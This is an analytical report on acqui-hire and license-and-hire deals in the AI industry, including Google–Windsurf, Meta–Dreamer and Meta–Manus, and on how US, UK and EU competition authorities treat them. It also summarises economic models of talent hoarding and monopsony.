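Windsurf's investors did much better than Inflection's, but most of its employees spent a weekend not knowing whether they would get anything.

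Windsurf had first agreed to sell itself to OpenAI for about $3 billion. That deal collapsed in July 2025, partly because Microsoft's contract with OpenAI would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*. On July 11, Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and a small group of researchers for its DeepMind laboratory. Google took no stake in the company, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025).

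Windsurf's announcement, which Cognition has since republished as *The Next Stage of Windsurf*, described the changes as a chance to concentrate on business customers. Windsurf said that most of its "world-class team" would stay, and made its head of business, Jeff Wang, interim chief executive. But Wang later said that "people were crying" when he told the staff, according to Axios' *Coding startup Windsurf aims to rise from its own ashes* (2025).

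Windsurf's employees had good reason to worry about their stock options. On the usual four-year schedule, recent hires had not yet earned any, because of a one-year minimum known as a cliff. Many contracts let employees earn their options sooner if another company acquires the startup. But Carta pointed out the next day that those clauses might not apply, because Google had not acquired Windsurf.

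Suppose an engineer had joined Windsurf ten months before the Google deal. None of her options had vested because she had not reached her first anniversary. She owned no shares, so she would have received nothing from a payment to shareholders. If Google had bought the whole company, her contract might have let her keep some or all of her options. The license-and-hire deal could therefore leave her with less money than an acquisition would have, even if Google paid the same amount.

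Carta wrote in an updated post, *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All*, that Windsurf employees with vested shares now seemed likely to be paid. It was still unclear what would happen to the others, including those who had worked there for less than a year, who by Carta's account made up most of the workforce.

How much the shareholders received is also uncertain. Sacra's *Codeium*, a profile under Windsurf's former name, says that about $1.2 billion of Google's money went to investors and another $1.2 billion to pay packages for the people it hired, which would average almost $29 million each for about 42 people. But Sacra doesn't give a source for the split, and Carta had described the whole $2.4 billion as a licence fee for the shareholders. Sacra also puts the investors' return at "roughly 4x", though $1.2 billion would be nearly five times the $243 million Windsurf had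 raised. Part of the $1.2 billion may have gone to founders and employees who owned shares.

If Sacra is right about the split, the Windsurf deal is an example of the conflict between pay and licence fees. About 42 people received as much as all the investors combined, while roughly 200 of their colleagues waited to hear whether their options were worth anything.

The people who stayed at Windsurf still had a working product, more than 350 business customers and $82 million in annualized sales. Google's licence was non-exclusive and Google had taken no shares, so Windsurf's new managers were free to look for a buyer. After a weekend of negotiations, they sold the company to Cognition, a competitor known for its coding agent, Devin. Cognition got the intellectual property, product, trademark and remaining staff, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Windsurf on the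 sale.

The employees fared better under Cognition's deal than under Google's. Cognition promised all of them a share of the proceeds, dropped the one-year cliff and let them earn their options faster, according to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*. Even without the faster schedule, the engineer in the example would have earned 10/48 of her options, or about 21%, instead of none.

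Their jobs were less secure. Three weeks after the purchase, Cognition dismissed 30 Windsurf employees and offered the other 200 or so nine months' salary to leave, according to Mascarenhas and Huang's *Cognition Offers Buyouts to Newly Acquired Windsurf Staff*. Anyone who stayed was expected to work six days and about 80 hours a week. Jeff Wang told Axios the offer was a fair way to let people decide whether they wanted to work like that, and predicted that "the vast majority" would stay.

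Windsurf employees who stayed may have made a lot of money. Cognition's valuation was about $4 billion when it bought Windsurf. It reached $26 billion in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026), and $48 billion in September, according to Sacra. The coverage doesn't show how much of the Windsurf payment was in Cognition stock or how long employees had to stay to receive it. If anyone got shares in July 2025 and kept them, the shares' value would have risen severalfold, even after new investors diluted their stake.

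Google had also left behind a sizeable business. Even after losing its founders, Windsurf had slightly more annualized revenue than its buyer, Cognition, which had $73 million in June 2025. However, according to Sacra, Windsurf was spending more on outside AI models than its customers paid. Losing the researchers helped reduce costs. Jeff Wang said their work had needed a lot of expensive computing, and that Windsurf could now use whichever company's model gave the best value.

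Windsurf's investors kept their shares after the Google deal, sources told Reuters, whose story Alriyadh Daily carried. They could profit from both that deal and Cognition's later purchase of the company, while employees who had not earned any shares depended entirely on the purchase. Cognition had no obligation to help them, and its offer was put together in three days. If no buyer had appeared, the staff would have had to run a loss-making company without its founders or best-known researchers, or divide up the remaining cash and close it.

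### Where Dreamer differs

Dreamer's employees avoided this risk because they all reportedly got jobs at Meta. But this also left no one to take over the company, as Jeff Wang did at Windsurf. In each of the five earlier deals, some employees stayed and a named person became chief executive. Dreamer did not announce a successor to Singleton or a plan for the business.

Dreamer was much less likely than Windsurf to be sold after its deal, because a buyer would have got code and a brand but no employees, and few customers if any. Cognition wanted Windsurf's sales and marketing staff, which it was short of, as much as its software. Groq came closest to Dreamer in the share of its staff who left, but it kept a tenth of its workforce to run a cloud service with paying customers.

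Dreamer was also at a much earlier stage. Its beta was about five weeks old, and it had announced no revenue. Windsurf's product had hundreds of thousands of daily users, and Character.AI's had millions. Even Inflection, whose business had disappointed its investors, had trained a large AI model that Microsoft could offer to its own customers. Dreamer had less technology to license, which makes it more likely that Meta mainly wanted the team.

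None of the coverage of the Dreamer deal gives a price, which is also unusual. Bloomberg reported the price of Google's deal with Windsurf on the day it was announced, and The Information reported the price of Microsoft's deal with Inflection within days.

The simplest explanation is that the sum was small, so reporters had less reason to pursue it. Dreamer also had fewer people who might have talked. At Windsurf, about 200 people strongly wanted to know where the money had gone, and their complaints spread quickly on social media. Dreamer's whole staff had just started work at Meta and were probably paid partly in Meta stock, so they had good reason to keep quiet. So did its investors, if they were satisfied with the payout.

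### Meta's stake in Scale AI and purchase of Moltbook

Between June 2025 and March 2026, Meta hired startup leaders in at least three ways other than the license-and-hire deal it used with Dreamer.

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, for $14.3 billion. That price implies that the whole company was worth about $29 billion. The shares carried no votes, so Meta got no formal control over Scale, although it had also hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale paid the money to its shareholders, who kept their remaining interest in the company.

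For the people involved, Meta's deal with Scale worked out much like a very large license-and-hire deal. The founder went to Meta, the investors got cash, and the startup continued under a new leader. Unlike a licensee, Meta also held a stake in Scale's future. That stake had drawbacks as well as benefits, because Scale had been selling its services to Meta's competitors. Google and OpenAI reportedly began moving work elsewhere soon after the deal, and in July 2025 Scale laid off about 14% of its staff.

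Meta's deal for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, was much smaller by comparison. The news broke on March 10, 2026, about six weeks after Moltbook became famous and less than two weeks before the Dreamer announcement. PYMNTS described the deal as an acquisition and reported that the founders, Matt Schlicht and Ben Parr, would join Meta Superintelligence Labs. Neither side published a price, and it is unclear whether Meta bought the shares of a company or just the website and its code.

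In the same month, one division of Meta hired the founders of Moltbook and Dreamer, two startups that worked on agents and had only just released a product. Meta reportedly bought Moltbook and licensed technology from Dreamer. Because Moltbook was also new, Dreamer's age can't explain why Meta did not buy it.

Meta has not explained why it treated the two startups differently. One likely reason is that Dreamer had venture investors to satisfy, while Moltbook had begun as Schlicht's personal project. Buying a company from a couple of founders is simple, and a more complicated contract may have offered little benefit, though this is only a guess.

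### How the Manus purchase ended

Meta's purchase of Manus was a conventional acquisition that lasted about eight months. Manus makes a general-purpose agent that can do research, write code and carry out other tasks for paying subscribers. Its founders were Chinese, and it had moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta announced the purchase on December 29, 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the Wall Street Journal put the price at more than $2 billion.

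Meta had already completed its purchase of Manus when it had to give the company back, as Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) shows. Some later accounts, including TechNode's, incorrectly describe the purchase as a proposed deal that fell through.

On April 27, 2026, China's main economic planning agency ordered the parties to withdraw Meta's acquisition of Manus. The agency's statement was one sentence long, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). China had reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law", according to an AFP report carried in VermögensZentrum's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal*.

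Separating the two companies took months. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told its employees to stop using Manus's product, according to Stan (2026), *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. On August 11 Manus announced that it would operate independently again. It warned users that it would delete some data created since the acquisition and gave them less than two weeks to copy it, according to Caixin Global's *Tech Brief (Aug. 12)* (2026).

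The amount Meta got back is unclear. Stan reported in early June that the founders were trying to raise $1 billion for a buyback. A week later The Information reported that early investors, including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Both reports describe plans, and later coverage doesn't confirm a final price. If the investors paid $2 billion, Meta recovered most of its money. At $1 billion, it would have lost at least half, unless it also received something else.

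Manus's annualized revenue reportedly grew from $100 million at the time of Meta's purchase to about $500 million by June. In October its parent company, Butterfly Effect, announced that it had raised more than $500 million from investors that again included Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the amount in Singapore dollars. Butterfly Effect was also considering a Hong Kong listing, but not before 2027.

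Manus could recover because Meta had bought and then returned a complete business. The founders went back to running it, and it still had its subscribers. Dreamer would be much harder to restore. If Meta gave up its licence, the engineers would still be Meta employees unless they resigned, and any who left would have to relaunch a product that has probably been closed since the spring.

### Why the deals took different forms

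Meta has documented a reason for only one of these choices, its purchase of Manus, and it explained the result it wanted rather than the legal form. A spokesperson said that there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests" and that Manus would stop operating in China, Fortune reported. A license-and-hire deal could not have ended Chinese ownership, because Tencent and the other Chinese investors would have kept their shares. Buying the company was the obvious way to get them to sell.

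Meta also said it wanted to "bring a leading agent to billions of people", which suggests that it valued Manus's product. Manus had paying subscribers, and a non-exclusive licence to its software would not have brought them to Meta. That helps explain why Meta bought Manus and not Dreamer, which had no comparable business. But large companies do not always buy startups that have revenue. Windsurf had $82 million in sales, and Google left that business for Cognition to buy.

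A Meta spokesperson said that the Moltbook team's arrival "opens up new ways for AI agents to work for people and businesses". This is a reason to hire the founders, but it doesn't explain why Meta bought the website. Similarly, Wang told employees in an internal post about Dreamer why Meta wanted people who build agents, but the published parts don't explain why it took a licence instead of buying the company.

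The reasons usually suggested for the Dreamer structure are therefore guesses, though some fit the facts better than others.

Meta may have wanted to avoid taking over Dreamer's obligations. Buying the company would have made Meta responsible for a service holding people's email and bank data, the payments promised to toolmakers, and any later claims from users. Under the licence, these obligations stayed with Dreamer. This motive is plausible given Meta's history of privacy disputes, but the benefit was probably modest because the beta was small and Meta could have closed it within weeks.

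Meta may also have wanted to spend more of its money on staff pay and less on the payout to Dreamer's shareholders, as Google apparently did with Windsurf. This explanation fits well because Meta mainly wanted Dreamer's staff. It would be easy to test if the pay packages and the licence fee became public.

China's opposition to Meta's purchase of Manus probably did not influence Meta's choice to hire Dreamer's team and license its technology instead of buying the company. China objected to the Manus purchase because it involved technology and founders from China. Dreamer was a San Francisco company founded by former Google and Stripe executives, so buying it would not have raised the same issue. China also issued its Manus order five weeks after the Dreamer deal, although Meta knew by March that it might have a problem because Chinese officials had said in January that they would examine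 the purchase.

Speed is another common explanation, though an incomplete one. Google signed its deal with Windsurf at about the time OpenAI's purchase of the company collapsed, when a longer negotiation might have let another bidder in. But a purchase can be signed just as quickly as a licence, and Cognition then agreed to buy the rest of Windsurf over a single weekend. The delay usually comes between signing and closing, when a large purchase may have to wait for competition authorities to review it.

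The Decoder suggested that Meta licensed Dreamer's technology to avoid merger review, and critics have said the same of the larger firms in most of these deals. Neither Meta nor Dreamer has given this as a reason. This explanation is less obvious for Dreamer than for Groq or Windsurf, because Meta might have been able to buy a startup with 17 employees and no known revenue without much difficulty.

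## Whether the structure avoids merger review

Meta almost certainly did not have to notify American competition authorities of a deal made up of job offers and a non-exclusive licence. But it may not have had to notify them of an ordinary purchase of Dreamer either, because the startup was so small. This is the main weakness in the claim that Meta took a licence to avoid merger review.

The Decoder guessed that the licence was "likely a move to avoid antitrust scrutiny". The newsletter *Meta's Stealthy Acqui-Hire of Dreamer* (2026) stated this as fact but cited no source. Neither discussed whether buying the company would have led to a review.

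### When American law requires a filing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department of large acquisitions before completing them. The companies must then wait, usually 30 days, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* (2026). During that time officials can let the deal proceed, sue to block it, or demand more documents, which can lengthen the wait by months.

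For deals that close on or after February 17, 2026, the lower filing threshold is $133.9 million. Mondaq's *FTC Ups HSR Act Thresholds in 2026 Annual Update* (2026) explains that above $535.5 million, companies must file whatever their size. Between those two prices, the filing requirement also depends on the companies' size. WilmerHale's *2026 HSR Threshold* (2026) gives the size limits as $267.8 million for one party and $26.8 million for the other. Meta easily passes the higher limit. For a startup that manufactures nothing and has little revenue, the lower limit applies to its total assets.

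| Price of an ordinary purchase of Dreamer | Would Meta have had to file? |
|---|---|
| $133.9 million or less | No |
| More than $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Only if Dreamer had at least $26.8 million in assets |
| More than $535.5 million | Yes, unless an exemption applied |

The act covers purchases of voting shares, assets and controlling stakes in unincorporated businesses. WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) contrasts these with hiring agreements and non-exclusive licences, which companies generally treat as outside the act. Neither transfers ownership. An exclusive licence, however, can count as the purchase of an asset, which may be one reason the larger firms in all five earlier deals settled for non-exclusive ones.

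Companies can't rely completely on this structure to avoid review. Under an FTC rule, officials must disregard any device used to avoid a filing and apply the act to the substance of the deal. Companies that fail to make a required filing can face penalties of more than $50,000 a day. WilmerHale therefore suggests that firms consider recording why they did not report a deal that would have met the thresholds as a purchase of assets. But the rule matters only if the underlying deal was large enough to report.

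The authorities can also investigate a deal that needed no filing. The Clayton Act, the main American merger law, prohibits buying shares or "any part of the assets" of a company if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially, as Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) explains. This prohibition applies whatever the price of the deal. To use the law against a license-and-hire deal, the government would have to persuade a court that the larger firm had acquired assets.

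A late challenge would also leave a court with few useful remedies. In Dreamer's case, a judge could perhaps cancel the licence, but could not order about 17 people to leave Meta and return to their old company.

### What a purchase of Dreamer would have required

If Meta had bought Dreamer for just enough to give the investors the 10% profit in the earlier illustration, and paid the founders and staff nothing for their shares, the price would have been $61.6 million, less than half the lower threshold. Most of the $80 million to $165 million range from the rough comparison with Inflection and Adept is also below that threshold.

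Even a much higher price might not have required a filing. Dreamer had announced no revenue, and its assets were probably mostly unspent cash. The earlier illustration assumed that $30 million was left, slightly more than the $26.8 million limit. If Dreamer's assets were actually below the limit, Meta could have paid its whole reported valuation of $500 million without filing. The law uses a company's most recent regular balance sheet, so whether a filing was required could have depended on when Dreamer last closed its books.

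Large technology firms often buy startups without filing for merger review. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) cites an FTC study of such deals by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft between 2010 and 2019. About 65% cost less than $25 million, and more than half involved companies with fewer than ten employees. Meta could therefore have bought a small company without a merger review, as it had before, and would not have needed a licence to avoid one.

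Meta's history with the FTC gives some support to the claim that it structured the deal to avoid merger review. In 2022 the agency sued to stop Meta from buying Within, the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app, but a judge refused to block the purchase. The FTC also spent years trying to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, until Meta won that case in November 2025. After these disputes, Meta might have preferred not to announce another acquisition, even one that needed no approval.

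But Meta doesn't seem to have had a general policy of avoiding acquisitions. It agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion three months before it hired the Dreamer team, and it reportedly bought Moltbook in the same month as the hiring. Manus is weaker evidence than its price suggests, because that deal may have been exempt from merger review. American rules exempt some purchases of foreign companies with few assets or sales in the United States.

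By March 2026, a license-and-hire deal was also a poor way to avoid regulators' attention. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had said on television in January that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires", as Bloomberg reported in *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026).

In Europe, the structure might have spared Meta from having to notify the European Commission. Meta is a gatekeeper under the European Union's Digital Markets Act, one of a few large platforms with extra duties. Gatekeepers must inform the Commission before they acquire a digital business, however small. The duty is only to provide information, but buying Dreamer would have triggered it. A license-and-hire deal triggers it only if the deal counts as a merger under EU law, and the Commission took the view in 2024 that one such deal did.

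On the evidence available, Meta probably had little or no American merger review to avoid. The claim that the deal's structure avoided review would be much stronger if Meta turns out to have paid well above $133.9 million in total and Dreamer had more than $26.8 million on its balance sheet.

### Speed, liabilities and tax

Speed is a plausible explanation for the deal's structure because a licence takes less work to complete than a purchase. A buyer has to examine a startup's contracts, debts and possible lawsuits, and get its shareholders to agree to the sale. A firm taking a licence mainly has to check whether the startup owns the code and can license it. This explanation doesn't depend on the 30-day wait, which doesn't apply to purchases below the filing threshold. If Meta had needed to file and had done so on March 23, it would normally have had to wait until about April 22 to complete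 the purchase.

A licence also left Dreamer's liabilities with Dreamer, but that was probably not decisive, because the product was only a small beta. A purchase contract can also cover that risk, usually by holding back part of the price until the period for claims has passed.

Tax looks more like a cost of the structure than a reason for it. On the $40 million licence fee from the earlier illustration, Dreamer would owe up to $8.4 million in federal tax before it could pay shareholders, who might then owe tax themselves. If Meta had bought their shares for $40 million instead, Dreamer would have owed no tax on the sale. Meta can normally deduct a licence fee over several years, but not the price of shares, so it might eventually save a similar amount in tax. The staff usually owe more tax under this structure too.

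Habit may also partly explain the choice of structure, since by March 2026 lawyers had at least five large license-and-hire deals to copy. Meta wanted the team and had little use for the rest of the company, so this type of contract suited it whether or not a purchase would have faced review.

### How Europe judged Microsoft's deal with Inflection

British, German and EU authorities have closely examined one license-and-hire deal, Microsoft's with Inflection. All three treated it as a merger in substance, but none blocked it.

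British merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise means the activities of a business, so it need not be a legal entity. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether Microsoft had acquired enough to continue Inflection's activities. The CMA found that the team's know-how and access to Inflection's technology let Microsoft carry on Inflection's plans for consumer products. It added that a team with relevant know-how might be enough "even without further assets".

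The CMA also needed a connection to the UK market. It counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's activities, which gave Microsoft and Inflection together more than 25% of UK visits to chatbot websites. Inflection added no more than five percentage points to that share.

The CMA cleared the deal on competition grounds in September 2024. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of visits and had not sustained its user growth. Its makers had emphasised emotional intelligence, but competitors told the CMA that they did not see this as a serious threat, and they could easily copy features that became popular. Inflection's plans to sell AI models to businesses were at an early stage, and none of the potential customers who had looked at the models named a feature that made them more attractive than those of established suppliers.

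Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reached a similar view of the structure in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024). It read the contracts between Microsoft, Inflection and Inflection's shareholders and called the deal a de facto takeover. Microsoft paid more than €400 million, the threshold above which German merger law can cover the purchase of a company with little revenue. But the law also requires the company to have substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users. The authority therefore ended its inquiry without judging the effect on competition. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection*, the authority had until recently not thought it could apply merger law to direct hiring.

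The European Commission had dropped the case on September 18, 2024, which left the German authority to decide whether to review the deal. In a statement carried by IEU Monitoring (2024), the Commission called the agreements "a structural change in the market" that amounted to a merger. Inflection's revenue was too low for the Commission to review the deal automatically, so several EU countries asked for a review. On September 3, 2024, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina that a country can refer a merger only if its own authority has the power to review it. The Dutch authority, ACM, then withdrew its request because it had no power over deals below its national thresholds, and the other countries withdrew theirs.

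Microsoft welcomed the outcome, and a spokesperson said that hiring talent "promotes competition and should not be treated as a merger" (Foo, 2024, *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*). The Commission had considered Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff a merger, but it had lost the power to act on that view.

Under the British approach, Meta's deal with Dreamer would probably count as acquiring an enterprise, because Meta licensed the technology and hired nearly the whole team, which said it would continue its mission at Meta. Dreamer's connection to Britain is much less certain. Since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal in which a very large firm has at least a third of some British market and the other company has any real connection to the country. Dreamer might have met this test if its beta had British users. The CMA has four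 months to open a full investigation after the facts of a completed deal become public, so if the March announcements were detailed enough, the deadline passed in July 2026.

The German test would be harder to meet. Meta probably paid less than €400 million, and a small beta with a waiting list is unlikely to amount to substantial operations in Germany.

### European policy since the Inflection case

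The European Commission has tried to regain some of the jurisdiction it lost. According to WilmerHale, the outgoing head of its competition department reportedly said in August 2025 that it was encouraging EU countries to refer acqui-hires below the EU thresholds. This works only for countries that can "call in" small deals for review. The Commission and national authorities have since issued a joint statement on how to use these powers.

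On April 30, 2026, the Commission published draft merger guidelines. Chambers' *Draft Merger Guidelines Out* (2026) explains that they would apply to the labour market as well as to products, so the Commission could object to a merger that leaves specialised workers with fewer employers and lower pay.

The draft also has an "innovation shield", a presumption that certain deals involving research and development are harmless, but Meta would not qualify for it. For example, a firm buying a startup with a research project can rely on the shield unless the firm is the largest in its market or a gatekeeper, according to Skadden's *EC's Draft Merger Guidelines Open New Arguments for Merger Parties* (2026).

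Weil's *Scale on Up* (2026) expected the final guidelines by the end of 2026, with few changes from the draft, and Financier Worldwide's *New era for merger control* (2026) still described them as a draft in the October issue. The guidelines cover how the Commission assesses a merger, so they would not by themselves make a deal as small as Dreamer's subject to its review.

### What American authorities have done

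American inquiries into license-and-hire deals have been less public. The FTC reportedly began looking into Microsoft's deal with Inflection in June 2024. The next month, Reuters reported that the agency had asked Amazon for details of its deal with Adept. In May 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured its agreement with Character.AI to avoid review. These reports relied on unnamed sources, and regulators can ask such questions without accusing a company of wrongdoing.

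It is less clear whether regulators have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's deal with Groq. A January 2026 news report carried by LexisNexis grouped it with the Microsoft, Amazon and Meta deals, and said that regulators had scrutinised such deals but had not yet unwound any. The Groq deal was then about a month old, so this general remark is weak evidence of a separate inquiry into it.

Officials became more outspoken in 2026. On January 15, FTC commissioner Mark Meador warned companies against "creative deal structures", according to Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). Proskauer's *FTC Focus Antitrust Spotlight on Acqui-Hires, Noncompetes* reports that he argued the agency should look past a deal's legal form and ask whether it harms innovation and "access to specialized talent". The next day, Ferguson said the FTC might issue guidance, though he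 did not think one rule could fit every case. In February, several senators wrote to both agencies calling the deals "de facto mergers".

On March 25, two days after the Dreamer announcement, the FTC and the Justice Department published a *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). The request described licences combined with acqui-hires that leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies asked whether the existing filing rules dealt adequately with acqui-hires and certain non-exclusive licences, and were considering changes to cover them. The next day, the FTC's top antitrust official said that such deals appeared designed solely to avoid reporting (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

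That official's remark is the best support for The Decoder's guess, because the official sees confidential information about many deals. But the remark was about the practice in general, and Dreamer's position was different from that of the companies in the billion-dollar deals, which had an obvious merger filing to avoid.

The FTC has broadened its filing rules to cover licences before. In 2013 it decided that certain exclusive licences to drug patents counted as asset purchases, and a federal appeals court upheld the rule two years later. Extending it to non-exclusive licences would be a much bigger step, since companies grant them routinely. ITIF warned in its *Comments to DOJ and FTC Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) that many of the changes under consideration, which went well beyond acqui-hires, would fail a rigorous cost-benefit analysis.

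Ferguson returned to the subject in an interview with MLex (2026), published on June 18. He said the FTC was finding out about acqui-hires earlier and studying whether its existing powers were sufficient. He said these deals used to involve a handful of engineers, but now "billion-dollar" ones made him "a little nervous". He also argued that companies no longer needed such structures, because the agency would not delay a lawful deal. The coverage up to early December contains no report of a new rule or formal proposal on acqui-hires.

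In a separate case in February 2026, a federal judge struck down the longer notification form that the FTC had introduced a year earlier. The case concerns how much information companies must provide when they file, and it has not changed which deals need a filing.

No authority is publicly known to have looked at the Dreamer deal. The agencies named no company involved in an acqui-hire in their March 25 request, and they had probably written most of it before Meta announced the deal. Ferguson did not mention Dreamer in the published interview. The FTC normally keeps investigations confidential, so it could have asked Meta a few questions privately. But Dreamer had 17 employees, so the deal looks much more like the small ones Ferguson remembered than the ones that worried him.

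### How hiring a team could harm competition

Merger law mostly deals with firms that buy a competitor or a startup that might become one. Benkert and colleagues cite research on the drug industry that classed 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions as attempts to stop future competition.

Dreamer could have become a competitor to Meta's Muse, but a regulator using the CMA's reasoning would probably not have seen it as much of a threat. Dreamer had only thousands of users, had just opened its beta and ran on other companies' AI models, and several much larger firms were building agents. Meta was also behind in the field, so hiring the team may have strengthened competition among the large firms.

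Firms often defend such deals by saying they only wanted the people. Facebook bought the file-sharing startup Drop.io in 2010, promptly closed it and hired its chief executive. *Acquihiring for Monopsony Power* (Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke, 2024) quotes Zuckerberg as saying that year, "We buy companies to get excellent people." Two groups of economists have used mathematical models to study whether a deal made only for people can still do harm.

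### Hiring people to keep them from a competitor

Benkert and colleagues studied what they call talent hoarding, when a firm employs people who would be more productive elsewhere. In their model, two equal firms compete in one market and a startup operates in another, so neither firm would remove a competitor by buying the startup. One firm discovers the startup first and learns whether the team would suit it well or badly, but not how well the team would suit its competitor. If the first firm doesn't buy the startup, the competitor gets a chance to.

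Suppose each firm earns $100 million and the startup is worth $20 million to its founder. A firm that hires a well-suited team earns $130 million before paying for the startup, and its competitor's profit falls to $80 million. A firm that hires a badly suited team earns $110 million.

Buying a badly suited team for $20 million leaves the first firm with $90 million, which is $10 million less than if nobody bought the startup. But if it holds back and the team suits the competitor, its profit falls to $80 million. Buying becomes worthwhile once the chance of this is high enough:

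minimum chance = ($20 million + $100 million − $110 million) ÷ ($100 million − $80 million) = 50%

Above 50%, the first firm buys a team it can't use well, just to keep it away from the competitor. The startup and the buyer together earn $110 million, less than the $120 million they would have earned separately.

Consumers lose the startup's product in an acqui-hire, but they benefit if the larger firm improves. Suppose that consumers get $100 million of value from the two firms and $20 million from the startup. After a good match they get $130 million in total, and after a bad match $105 million. If the chance of a good match is below 50%, firms buy only teams that suit them, and consumers gain. If it is above 60%, the good matches make up for the bad ones. A ban on acqui-hires would therefore help consumers only if the chance were between 50% and 60%, and regulators would rarely know it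 that precisely.

Several of the model's conditions do not fit Dreamer well:

- The first firm has an advantage because it finds the startup before its competitor does. Dreamer's founders were well known, and Google's parent owned part of the company through CapitalG.
- Hoarding becomes less likely when the startup can bargain for a high price. Dreamer had money in the bank and founders who could easily have found other jobs.
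- With many competitors, each firm has less to lose if one of them gets the team. Meta faced OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others in AI agents.
- A firm that hoards people has little productive work for them. Meta made Singleton a vice president within six months and launched a product close to what his team had been building.

The model does give some reason for caution about Meta. Hoarding is more likely when one firm dominates a market and fears a challenger, and Meta dominates social networking, though it trailed in agents. The economists also found that hoarding can lead to more layoffs in a downturn, when a firm stops worrying that a competitor will hire the people it lets go. If Meta dismissed most of the team in its next round of cuts, hoarding would look more plausible, though still not certain.

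The paper also considers firms that buy a stake in a startup and use it to block a competitor's offer. Alphabet's fund had a stake in Dreamer, but Meta still hired the team. The fund either could not block the deal or preferred the payout.

### Gaining power over wages

In a 2025 paper in Management Science, Bar-Isaac and colleagues asked a different question: why would a firm that wants only a startup's employees pay its shareholders anything? They argue that the payment removes the employer most likely to bid against the firm for those employees. This gives the firm monopsony power, which is a buyer's power over prices, in this case the employees' pay.

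In the basic model, one employee can work for the startup or for a larger firm. She enjoys working at the startup more, perhaps because she believes in its mission, and this is worth some money to her. The larger firm can either offer her a job directly or buy the startup first.

Suppose she produces $500,000 a year at the startup and $550,000 at the larger firm. Working at the startup is worth an extra $100,000 to her, and neither firm can pay her less than $200,000.

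If the larger firm tries to hire her directly, the startup will bid up to $500,000 to keep her. The larger firm would have to offer $600,000, more than she would produce for it, to make up for what she enjoys about the startup. She therefore stays, and the competition raises her wage to $450,000.

If the larger firm buys the startup, it pays the shareholders the $300,000 they would have earned from her work at the lowest wage. It can then pay her $200,000, because no other employer is bidding for her. It spends $500,000 in total on someone who produces $550,000. She loses more than half her pay and the job she liked better. The move is also wasteful, because she gives up $100,000 of enjoyment to produce an extra $50,000.

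In a more general version, the larger firm can still try to hire the employee if the startup rejects its offer. That threat makes the shareholders accept a lower price, and it can lead to wasteful deals even when the employee has no special attachment to the startup. In another version, with several employees, a firm that needs only a few of them may hire them directly, while a firm that can use the whole team is more likely to buy the startup.

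Meta bought no shares in Dreamer, as in direct hiring, but the way the staff left was closer to a purchase in the model. In the model, a startup facing direct hiring fights to keep its staff. Dreamer instead agreed to let all its staff leave and received a fee for its technology. An engineer who turned Meta down would have been left at a company with no colleagues.

The founders were probably protected. Bar-Isaac and colleagues found that an employee with the power to veto the deal can only gain from it. Dreamer's founders could have refused to join Meta, which would have had little reason to pay for the company without them. The other engineers had much less influence over the deal.

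Even so, Meta probably didn't gain much power over their wages. In the model, only a few employers can make full use of the employee's skills, and the economists note that competition from other buyers weakens the effect. People who had built a working agent platform could have looked for jobs at many AI companies in 2026, and California law left them free to take one. The best test would be to compare Meta's pay offers with what other firms offered similar engineers.

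The economists also discussed ordinary explanations for paying shareholders, such as lower taxes or the difficulty of hiring a whole team. They found these unconvincing because firms often hire teams directly, and firms that buy startups break up more than a fifth of the teams they acquire. They did not consider the threat of investor lawsuits. Dreamer had several large funds among its backers, so this threat is a simpler explanation of the payout than control over wages.

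### The argument that such deals encourage startups

Defenders of these deals reply that such deals make it easier to start and fund a company. Most startups fail, so investors' willingness to back one depends partly on how much money they recover if it does not succeed on its own.

Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups. One pays back $80 million and the other nine pay back nothing, so the fund loses $20 million. If large firms hire the teams from four of those nine and the fund gets its $10 million back each time, it makes $20 million instead. It can then raise money for ten more startups. Founders may also take more risks if failure is likely to end in a good job.

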